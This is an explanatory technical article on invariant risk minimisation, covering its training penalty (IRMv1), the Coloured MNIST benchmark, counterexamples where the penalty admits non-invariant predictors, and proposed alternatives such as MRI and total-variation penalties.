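# Invariant risk minimisation: faults in its training and benchmarks, and the proposed corrections

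## The invariance principle, its training objective and the Coloured MNIST test

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a machine-learning method that trains a model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often score well on data that resemble their training set but badly once conditions change.

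The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed recognition algorithms that handled cows in Alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified them on a beach. In the paper's own dataset, from twenty camera traps, classifiers trained on images from a handful of locations did poorly at new ones.

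Standard practice is to shuffle photographs from different sources together, which removes the evidence that grass is a worse clue than the shape of the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the sources separate. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass is strongly linked to "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, while the animal's shape identifies it equally well in both.

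### Environments, risk and the goal

An *environment* (a domain, in much of the literature) is one source or condition of data, with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in some environments but weakens or reverses in others. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment.

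The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ and minimises the average loss over all the examples. It is the baseline against which researchers compare every method here. The aim of IRM is different. It is a low risk in the worst case over all environments that could arise, including those nobody has sampled:

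$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

Nobody can minimise this directly, since $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is mostly unobserved. Minimising the worst risk among the training environments instead gains little. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. It therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments and absorbs spurious correlations in the same way.

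Their smallest example has two inputs, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 for any $\sigma^2$, but fits the training data much worse. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ its mean squared error is 10, against 0.91 for the regression on both inputs. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, however, any predictor with weight on $X_2$ has a very large error, while the regression on $X_1$ is as good as before. Looking for invariance therefore means accepting a higher training error,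 sometimes a much higher one.

### From causal discovery to a learned representation

The invariant predictor in that example is also the causal one, and the use of invariance to find causes is older than IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction, based on a known property of causal models. The distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on any variables other than the target.

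In its main, linear form, the procedure tests, for each subset of the candidate variables, whether one set of coefficients and one distribution of errors fit every environment. It reports only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. The true causes form one of the passing subsets with high probability, so the procedure rarely reports a variable that is not a cause. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, the activity of one gene varied clearly more under intervention than under observation alone. Once Peters and colleagues conditioned on the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed.

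This does not work for images, because the method needs input variables that could plausibly be causes, and no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable. The test of equal error distributions is too strict even for the two-input example above, where the noise in $Y$ differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation and weakened the condition that the representation must satisfy.

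### The IRM problem

IRM divides the model into two parts. The *representation* $\phi$ turns an input into features, and the *head* $w$ is the classifier that turns those features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w \circ \phi$. The training problem is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \phi) = \min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \phi) \ \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

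The sum on the left is the ordinary training loss. The constraint on the right requires that, with $\phi$ fixed, no head $w'$ has a lower loss than $w$ in any environment. If $\phi$ passes on the background colour, the best head for a country where 90% of cows stand on grass will give green more weight than the best head for a country where 80% do. No single $w$ is then optimal in both countries, so the constraint excludes that $\phi$.

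For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the constraint is equivalent to requiring that the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \phi(X)=h]$, be equal in all training environments for every feature value $h$ that they share. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by one of the inventors of IRM, restates the condition for cross-entropy and unrestricted heads as independence of the label from the environment given $\phi(X)$.

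The problem needs both the constraint and the loss term. A representation that maps every image to the same value satisfies the constraint whenever each label has the same frequency in every environment, but it is useless for prediction, so the loss term is needed to exclude it.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The problem has two levels, because each constraint is itself a minimisation whose solution changes with $\phi$. Solving it takes too much computation for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues made it practical through a series of simplifications, and several later disputes are about what those simplifications lost.

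*Invariant Risk Minimization* first restricted the head to a linear function, so that the prediction is $w^\top \phi(x)$. The hard constraint can then become a penalty, if there is a good measure of how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The distance between $w$ and the environment's own best head is a poor measure. In the two-input example, suppose $\phi$ passes on $X_2$ multiplied by a small number $c$. The best head compensates with a coefficient that grows as $c$ shrinks, so the distance also grows, then drops abruptly at $c = 0$, the value that training should find. For squared error, the paper instead measured how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the least-squares solution. Up to a constant factor, that quantity is the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it changes smoothly with $c$.

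Training could still remove the penalty without removing the spurious feature. Multiplying $\phi$ by a small number and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the gradient with respect to $w$ towards zero. Fixing the head prevents this, and the simplest fixed head is the number 1. A linear head produces a single score for each input, so one can absorb the head into the representation by calling that score $\phi(x)$. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, proved that, with an unrestricted representation, linear heads of any dimension allow exactly the same set of invariant predictors as a single scalar head.

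For a convex, differentiable loss, the head $w = 1$ is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when

$$\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) = 0.$$

This derivative has a plain meaning. It shows whether the loss in environment $e$ would fall if one scaled all the model's scores up or down by a common factor. The last step softens the requirement of a zero derivative into a penalty on its square, which gives IRMv1:

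$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to the average loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM. The head stays fixed during training and is used only to compute the penalty, whose gradient acts on $\phi$. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the name IRMv0 for a closely related method that trains a head and penalises the full gradient with respect to it.

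IRMv1 is a single-level problem that ordinary gradient descent can optimise, though it is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. Every invariant predictor passes its scalar test, but Kamath and colleagues showed that some non-invariant predictors pass too.

### Coloured MNIST

To test the method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task in which they controlled the spurious correlation. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each environment is defined by its *label noise* $\alpha$, which is how often the digit disagrees with the label, and its *colour flip rate* $\beta$, which is how often the colour disagrees with the label.

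Each image first receives a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. With probability $\alpha$ the recipe flips this label, and the result is the final label that the model must predict. The recipe then copies the final label, flips the copy with probability $\beta$, and colours the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0. Written as pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$, the environments give these accuracies to a rule that looks only at the digit and to one that looks only at the colour:

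| Environment | $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Digit alone | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0.25, 0.1) | 75% | 90% |
| Training | (0.25, 0.2) | 75% | 80% |
| Test | (0.25, 0.9) | 75% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both training environments, so a method that only minimises training error will tend to use colour. At test time, colour usually indicates the wrong label. The only sign in training that colour is unreliable is that it is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other.

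An invariant predictor has to ignore colour, because the relationship between colour and label changes with $\beta$, and rely on the digit's shape. The recipe flips a quarter of the labels at random, regardless of shape, so even a model that recognises every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. A model could score 90% in the test environment by reversing the relationship between colour and label seen in training, but nothing in the training data would justify doing so.

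Kamath and colleagues used a reduced version of the task in which the effect of the penalty is easy to check by hand. It replaces the image with two values, digit group and colour, and writes both of them and the label as $+1$ or $-1$. If the loss is half the squared error and a predictor outputs $c$ times the colour, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is $c\,(c - (1-2\beta))$. Apart from the useless solution $c = 0$, this is zero at $c = 0.8$ when $\beta = 0.1$ and at $c = 0.6$ when $\beta = 0.2$, so no nonzero $c$ makes it zero in both environments. For a predictor that outputs $c$ times the digit group, the derivative is $c\,(c - (1-2\alpha))$, which is zero at $c = 0.5$ in both. IRM selects this predictor, and its loss is 0.375 in both training and test. The ERM predictor's test loss is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always answering zero.

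On the actual images, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. The row for IRM comes from IRMv1.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

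ERM relied on colour, as the design predicts. Its training accuracy is a little above the 85% that colour alone would give on average, presumably because the network also memorised some of the noisy labels. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test time. The greyscale model receives no colour information, so it shows what these networks can achieve without the spurious feature. IRM scored about six points below it. IRM's results also varied more from run to than those of any other model. When the researchers plotted the frequency of each label against the network's score, the curves for the different environments were closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they still separated at extreme scores. The researchers suspected that there were too few examples at those scores to estimate the difference.

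Coloured MNIST became the standard test for methods of this kind, and researchers still use its design. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text by inserting words that agree with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test set.

### Two variants and the faults found since

Two later methods keep the training loss and replace the IRMv1 penalty. The first, risk extrapolation (REx), comes from Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Its common form penalises the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

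$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

A model that relies on colour has a lower risk where colour is more reliable, so pressure towards equal risks is pressure against colour. The second, Fishr, comes from Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{e} \| v_e - \bar v \|^2.$$

Here $v_e$ is the variance, over the examples of environment $e$, of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $\bar v$ is the mean of these variances, so the penalty encourages the gradient variances to be similar in every environment. With the settings chosen for IRM, Ramé and colleagues measured Coloured MNIST test accuracies of 65.6% for IRM, 67.2% for REx and 71.2% for Fishr. They regarded the task as a proof of concept that cannot guarantee success on real data.

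That caution was justified, since ERM often matches IRM on natural datasets, and Lopez-Paz now writes that the evidence for IRM's superiority "was limited". Part of the problem is how researchers train and test these methods. Zhang and colleagues identified three faults: very large training batches, evaluation in a single test environment, and, in one variant of IRM, a separate head for each training environment, although the principle requires one shared head. Other researchers have found further faults in the penalty, the choice of environments, network size, hyperparameter tuning and the benchmark datasets.

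## How the trained penalty differs from the invariance principle

The gap between IRM and IRMv1 exists even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. IRM requires the expected label given the features to be equal in all training environments, whereas IRMv1 penalises only the derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a common scaling of the scores. For half the squared error, the loss in most of the small examples below, that derivative is

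$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\phi(X)\,(\phi(X)-Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\phi(X)\,\big(\phi(X)-\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\phi(X)]\big)\Big].$$

An invariant predictor with the best head outputs the expected label. The inner bracket is then zero at every output, so the derivative is zero. A zero derivative does not imply invariance, however, because the derivative is an average over all outputs, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. A predictor can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, by different amounts in each environment, and still incur no penalty.

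### The two-bit counterexample

Kamath and colleagues showed that this happens in their two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, whose only inputs are the digit group and the colour. They compared ERM and exact IRM with a version of IRM that requires the scalar derivative to be exactly zero in every training environment. IRMv1 approaches this last version, called scalar-head IRM here, as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows.

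In the standard environments, $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, scalar-head IRM finds the same digit-only predictor as exact IRM. It fails to do so in $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, even though the task looks easier there because the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time and the colour only 80% or 75%. The table gives the outputs for digit group $+1$; reversing the signs and colours gives those for digit group $-1$.

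| Training environments | Predictor | Output if colour is $+1$ | Output if colour is $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) | ERM | 0.8889 | −0.3077 |
| | IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Scalar-head IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.25) | ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 |
| | IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Scalar-head IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 |

In the low-noise case, scalar-head IRM depends on colour more than ERM does, but one can check by hand that it still satisfies its constraint. In $(0.1, 0.2)$ the two bits agree when both match the label (probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$) or both contradict it (probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$). They therefore agree in 74% of examples, and the expected label when both are $+1$ is $(0.72-0.02)/0.74 = 0.946$. The same arithmetic gives the other rows. By symmetry, each row also covers the inputs with both signs reversed.

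| Environment | Output | Share of examples | Expected label | Contribution to the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.9557 | 74% | 0.946 | +0.007 |
| | 0.2943 | 26% | 0.385 | −0.007 |
| (0.1, 0.25) | 0.9557 | 70% | 0.929 | +0.018 |
| | 0.2943 | 30% | 0.500 | −0.018 |

The contributions cancel in each environment, so the penalty is zero. But when the output is 0.2943, the expected label is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, which violates IRM's invariance principle.

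The consequences appear in a test environment $(0.1, 0.9)$, where colour usually contradicts the label:

| Environment | ERM | IRM | Scalar-head IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Exact IRM has a slightly higher training loss than ERM, but its loss stays at 0.18 at test time. Scalar-head IRM does worse than ERM. Raising $\lambda$ also makes IRMv1 worse, because its solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar-head one and relies more on colour along the way.

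Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation that shows when the extra solutions exist. By the symmetry of the problem, one can look at predictors of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $x_1$ the digit and $x_2$ the colour. Write $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ for their correlations with the label. A zero derivative in environment $e$ then means

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e.$$

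Subtracting this equation for one environment from that for another leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the predictor ignores colour, and $w_1$ is either $0$ or $a$. If $w_2$ is not zero, then

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

The square root is real and nonzero only if $a^2 > 1/2$, which means $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Standard Coloured MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, so the original test could not have exposed the problem. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the formulas give $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = \pm 0.331$, and the positive sign reproduces the outputs 0.9557 and 0.2943.

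Neither extra solution depends on $\beta_e$, so each has a zero derivative in every environment with that $\alpha$. Adding more such environments therefore cannot remove these solutions and can only change which solution has the lowest average loss. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the invariant predictor has the lowest average loss if the average colour flip rate in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Below that range, the solution with positive $w_2$ has the lowest loss, and above it, the solution with negative $w_2$ does.

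The problem occurs with logistic loss as well as squared error. With training environments $(0.05, 0.1)$ and $(0.05, 0.2)$, exact IRM under logistic loss outputs 2.94 for digit group $+1$ regardless of colour, while scalar-head IRM outputs 4.98 for one colour and 0.90 for the other. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern for any $\alpha$ below 0.077.

All three predictors for the low-noise environments give an output with the same sign as the digit, so each has 90% accuracy in every environment, including the test environment. In the square-loss formulas, $w_1 > |w_2|$ as long as the digit is not a perfect predictor. The extra solutions therefore make a model's confidence depend on colour without changing its answers, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not detect them.

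### The same environments with images

A network that learns from images may not reach the solution that the algebra predicts. Kamath and colleagues trained the fully connected architecture from the original Coloured MNIST experiments with squared error, in 100 runs with random hyperparameters and data splits. On the standard environments, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though not quite as low as the best invariant predictor. On the low-noise environments, the two methods had about the same test loss. For each method, the low-noise run with the lowest training objective did about as well at test time as a model that always outputs zero.

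IRMv1 did no worse than ERM there, whereas the exact solution would do worse. The results came closer to the theory when the network had separate branches for the greyscale digit and the colour, which is closer to the two-bit setting. The predicted failure was clearest when the features also swapped roles, so that colour was invariant and the digit spurious. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss. In neural networks, then, the counterexample removes IRMv1's advantage over ERM more reliably than it makes IRMv1 worse than ERM.

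A small penalty also does not guarantee that a predictor will behave invariantly in a new environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that equals the best invariant one on nearly all the training data and the ERM solution on the remaining inputs. Its gradient penalty is tiny, but in a test environment far from the training data, it behaves like ERM on almost every input.

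### Limits of exact invariance

Replacing the scalar test with the full condition would remove the two-bit failure, but three difficulties would remain. One is that an invariant predictor need not have the same loss in every environment. Kamath and colleagues built a family of environments with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. In all of them $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1] = 0.3X_1$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_2] = 0.3X_2$, so $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant predictors. A parameter $\theta$, between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, sets how often $X_2$ is zero and therefore uninformative. The squared-error losses are

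$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e.$$

If every training environment has a negative $\theta$, IRM selects $0.3X_2$ because that predictor has the lower training loss. But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss rises to 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a better worst case. A stricter condition, that the joint distribution of labels and features be the same in every environment, would prevent this mistake. It would also make the problem unsolvable whenever label frequencies differ between environments, so Kamath and colleagues considered it too strict for general use.

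Invariance across the training environments must also hold in environments outside training. In the two-bit family with fixed $\alpha$, any two distinct environments determine the full set of invariant predictors, but this result depends on how the family is built. Suppose instead that a single parameter indexes the environments, and that increasing it changes only the colour flip rate over the first quarter of its range and only the label noise after that. The digit would then look invariant even with infinitely many training environments from the first quarter, although its relation to the label changes over the rest of the range.

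Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that is invariant across a family, provided that the sets of possible inputs and labels are finite and the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of the parameters. An analytic function is one that a power series describes around every point, so it cannot change its behaviour abruptly, as the function in the example does. For the scalar condition, their proof needs training environments that cover a whole region of parameter values, not just two points. Theorems for other settings require many more than two environments.

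The third difficulty is sampling error. Two finite datasets almost never have exactly equal conditional averages, so with real data the exact constraint will usually leave no useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues started from the environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, where exact IRM and scalar-head IRM both find the digit-only predictor. When they changed each number by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, scalar-head IRM returned the zero predictor. IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and altered environments while $\lambda$ was small, but at larger values it returned the zero predictor on the altered ones. A soft penalty can therefore be more robust than the constraint it approximates, if $\lambda$ is not too large for the amount of data. They also suggested letting the shared head be worse than the best head in each environment by up to a small margin $\varepsilon$,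 but left open how to train a network that way.

### Comparing environments with each other

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, traced the failure to the way IRM produces invariance. IRM never compares two environments directly. It compares each environment with a common standard and relies on that standard being the same for all. If $o$ is the model's output, the full condition is

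$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid o] = \sigma(o) \quad \text{in every environment } e,$$

where $\sigma$ depends only on the loss function (for squared error, $\sigma(o)=o$). The right side does not vary with $e$, so the left side cannot either. Restricting the head to a scalar turns the condition into

$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o\,\sigma(o)].$$

The right side is now an average over the outputs in environment $e$, so it changes when the distribution of those outputs changes. In the two-bit failure, the two sides are equal within each environment, but their shared value is 0.698 in $(0.1, 0.2)$ and 0.665 in $(0.1, 0.25)$.

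Huh and Baidya showed that this diagnosis also applies to richer heads, since a head built from several fixed nonlinear functions leads to more equations of the same kind, each with a right side that depends on the environment. Requiring equal derivatives instead of zero ones is not enough on its own. In a linear example with one invariant and one spurious feature, a non-invariant solution satisfied this relaxed constraint and had a lower training loss than the invariant one.

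Their alternative reverses the conditioning. They call it MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM", and it requires the average output for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y]$, to be equal across environments. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[oY] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[oY]$$

for every pair of training environments. This removes the two-bit failure. For the predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ the condition reads $w_1a + w_2b_1 = w_1a + w_2b_2$, and because $b_1$ and $b_2$ differ, $w_2$ must be zero. Minimising the squared error then gives $w_1 = a$, the predictor that exact IRM finds. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so the problem has a single optimum. In Huh and Baidya's linear example, gradient descent reached that optimum from every starting point they tried, whereas most of the IRMv1 runs ended somewhere else.

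Huh and Baidya's general theorem shows that, for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all dependence on spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. There is no such guarantee for nonlinear networks, only experimental evidence. Huh and Baidya tested both penalties on standard Coloured MNIST and on a low-noise version, in which the digit has 10% label noise and the colour flip rates are 0 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test time. They enforced each constraint both with a squared penalty, as in IRMv1, and with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier that grows as violations accumulate, so the penalty weight can be less extreme. The table gives cross-entropy test loss, which is 0.69 for a predictor that always answers 50%.

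| Method | Standard Coloured MNIST | Low-noise version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, squared penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, squared penalty | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| ERM trained without the spurious correlation | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With the squared penalty, IRMv1 collapsed to an output near zero for every input. The augmented Lagrangian fixed much of this in the low-noise version, so part of IRMv1's poor performance there comes from the optimisation and not from the constraint. The rest of its poor performance is consistent with the algebra. With the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had almost equal test accuracy in the low-noise version, 91% and 90%, although IRMv1's loss was much higher. Huh and Baidya reproduced this in the two-bit setting, where accuracy is the same for every predictor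 that gives the digit more weight than the colour, but training loss equals test loss only if the colour has no weight. They recommend reporting the loss alongside accuracy.

MRI assumes that the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, whereas exact IRM allows both to vary. If one country's photographs contain more cows than another's, a good predictor can violate the MRI-v1 condition. Like IRM, MRI needs environments whose inputs overlap. On two-class versions of two natural-image datasets, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither MRI nor IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM.

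### Sensitivity to scale

Even where the scalar condition has the right solution, the penalty depends on the units of the problem. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, examined a regression task from the original IRM paper, in which one group of variables causes the target and the target causes a second group. Earlier experiments had set the true regression coefficients to one, which is also the value of IRMv1's fixed head. Xiao and Madhyastha instead drew the underlying weights from normal distributions centred on zero. They compared two scales in four settings, which combined the presence or absence of a hidden common cause with two patterns of noise.

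IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings at a scale of 0.35, chosen to keep the coefficients near their usual size, but lost in all four at 0.1. ERM trained by gradient descent did about as well as the exact least-squares solution, so the general difficulty of optimising badly scaled problems does not explain the reversal. Xiao and Madhyastha suggested that IRMv1 finds poor solutions when the true coefficients are far from the fixed head, and that a badly tuned $\lambda$ may contribute.

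The formula supports the suspicion about $\lambda$. With squared error, dividing all labels and predictions by 10 divides the loss by 100 but the squared derivative by 10,000, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty a hundredth of its former weight relative to the loss. This cannot fully explain Xiao and Madhyastha's result, because they rescaled the weights but not the noise, which also changed the strength of the signal. Still, the same value of $\lambda$ can weight the penalty differently in different regression tasks.

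They also warned against judging invariance by the size of a coefficient. If the spurious variables have large values, a model can rely on them with only a small coefficient, so it can seem to ignore them when it does not. They call for better unit tests, meaning small problems with a known answer, run over a range of scales. Such tests would detect this fault but not correct it, and they would not fix the two-bit failure.

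### Total-variation penalties

A later line of work keeps the derivative and changes how the penalty combines it across environments. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, start from total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang treat the head $w$ as varying with the environment, so that the IRMv1 penalty becomes the average squared size of the risk's gradient in $w$. They propose to average the absolute size first and square the result:

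$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\phi)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\phi)|\,\big]\big)^2.$$

In image processing, a penalty on absolute changes favours functions that are flat except for a few jumps. Lai and Wang hope for a risk that is similarly flat across environments.

For two environments with derivatives $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the fixed head, the old penalty is proportional to $g_1^2 + g_2^2$ and the new total-variation penalty to $(|g_1|+|g_2|)^2$. Each penalty is zero exactly when both derivatives are zero. The predictor with outputs 0.9557 and 0.2943 therefore still has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so the two-bit failure remains.

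The supporting theory does not rule out this failure either, because it relies on the assumption that the environment affects the risk only through the head. Lai and Wang justify this assumption by arguing that $\phi$ is the invariant representation that training is meant to find. That justification does not apply when $\phi$ still contains colour.

They also proved that no fixed $\lambda$ can make their objective equivalent to minimising the worst-case risk. In their counterexample, a model fits the constant $-1$ with $w\phi$, where $w$ is spread evenly between $-0.9$ and $0.1$. The best worst-case choice is $\phi = 0$, but the penalised objective is $1 - 0.4\phi + \lambda\phi^2$, which is minimised at a positive $\phi$ for every $\lambda$. A $\lambda$ that varies with $\phi$ can make the two equivalent, and they give its formula as the worst risk minus the average risk, divided by the penalty.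 Computing it requires the worst risk over all environments, which is unknown.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the variable weight practical by learning it. A small second network takes the parameters of $\phi$ as input and outputs $\lambda$. Training alternates between adjusting $\phi$ to lower the whole objective and adjusting the second network to raise the penalty term. Wang and colleagues proved that any solution is what they call a semi-Nash equilibrium, in which the second network maximises the penalty for the current $\phi$, and $\phi$ minimises the objective given that the second network is re-optimised for every choice of $\phi$.

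The learned weight does not repair the two-bit case, because it multiplies the same derivative. At the 0.9557 predictor that derivative is zero in every environment with $\alpha = 0.1$, so no finite weight can make the penalty nonzero, although the loss ranges from 0.15 in training to 0.38 at test time. Larger weights may also do harm, since in this example a larger $\lambda$ moves the IRMv1 solution away from ERM and towards greater use of colour.

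Both papers report mostly small gains on other data. In Lai and Wang's hardest simulation, average test accuracy rose from 74.5% with IRM to 75.6% with their penalty, with standard deviations of about three points. On house prices, their penalty cut IRM's mean squared error from 0.82 to 0.44, but ERM also scored 0.44. Wang and colleagues' learned weight added 1.4 to 2.5 points to the fixed-weight version on four classification tasks. Results cannot be safely compared between the two papers, because the later paper's IRM baseline scored 86.7% on a simulation with the same three parameters. Wang and colleagues also report accuracies above 95% on a dataset called Colored MNIST, but it has ten digit classes and three background colours, and they removed the background colour from the images. It therefore does not test whether a model ignores a colour that predicts the label.

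## How many training environments are needed and how much they must differ

Every penalty described so far compares environments, so none can remove a spurious correlation that is equally strong in every environment. Suppose the colour flip rate in Coloured MNIST were 15% in both training environments. Colour would predict the label with 85% accuracy in both, and it would satisfy the invariance condition as well as digit shape does. When two environments have the same distribution, any representation has the same best head in both, and IRM reduces to ERM.

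A researcher who knows that colour is irrelevant can use that knowledge in training only by choosing environments in which the link between colour and label varies. Grunenwald and colleagues did this for text by inserting words whose link to the label varied between environments.

### Similar environments give a weak penalty

A small difference between environments helps only a little, as the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows. Let the colour flip rates in the two environments be $0.2 - g/2$ and $0.2 + g/2$, with a gap of $g$. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data outputs 0.6 times the colour. Its IRMv1 derivatives in the two environments have size $0.6g$ and opposite signs, so the total penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is $0.72g^2$. Cutting the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the penalty a hundred times smaller.

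Sampling error can hide a gap that small. With 1,000 examples per environment, chance alone produces differences of about 0.018 between the two measured flip rates. A larger penalty weight does not solve this because it also amplifies the noise, which led to Kamath and colleagues' zero predictor.

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the gap on the actual images. They kept the average colour flip rate at 0.2 and the label noise at 0.25, so colour always predicted the training labels better than the digit did. IRMv1 beat ERM at every nonzero gap and did better than chance once the gap reached 0.05. Its test accuracy kept rising with the gap and came close to the 70.6% that a greyscale model achieved.

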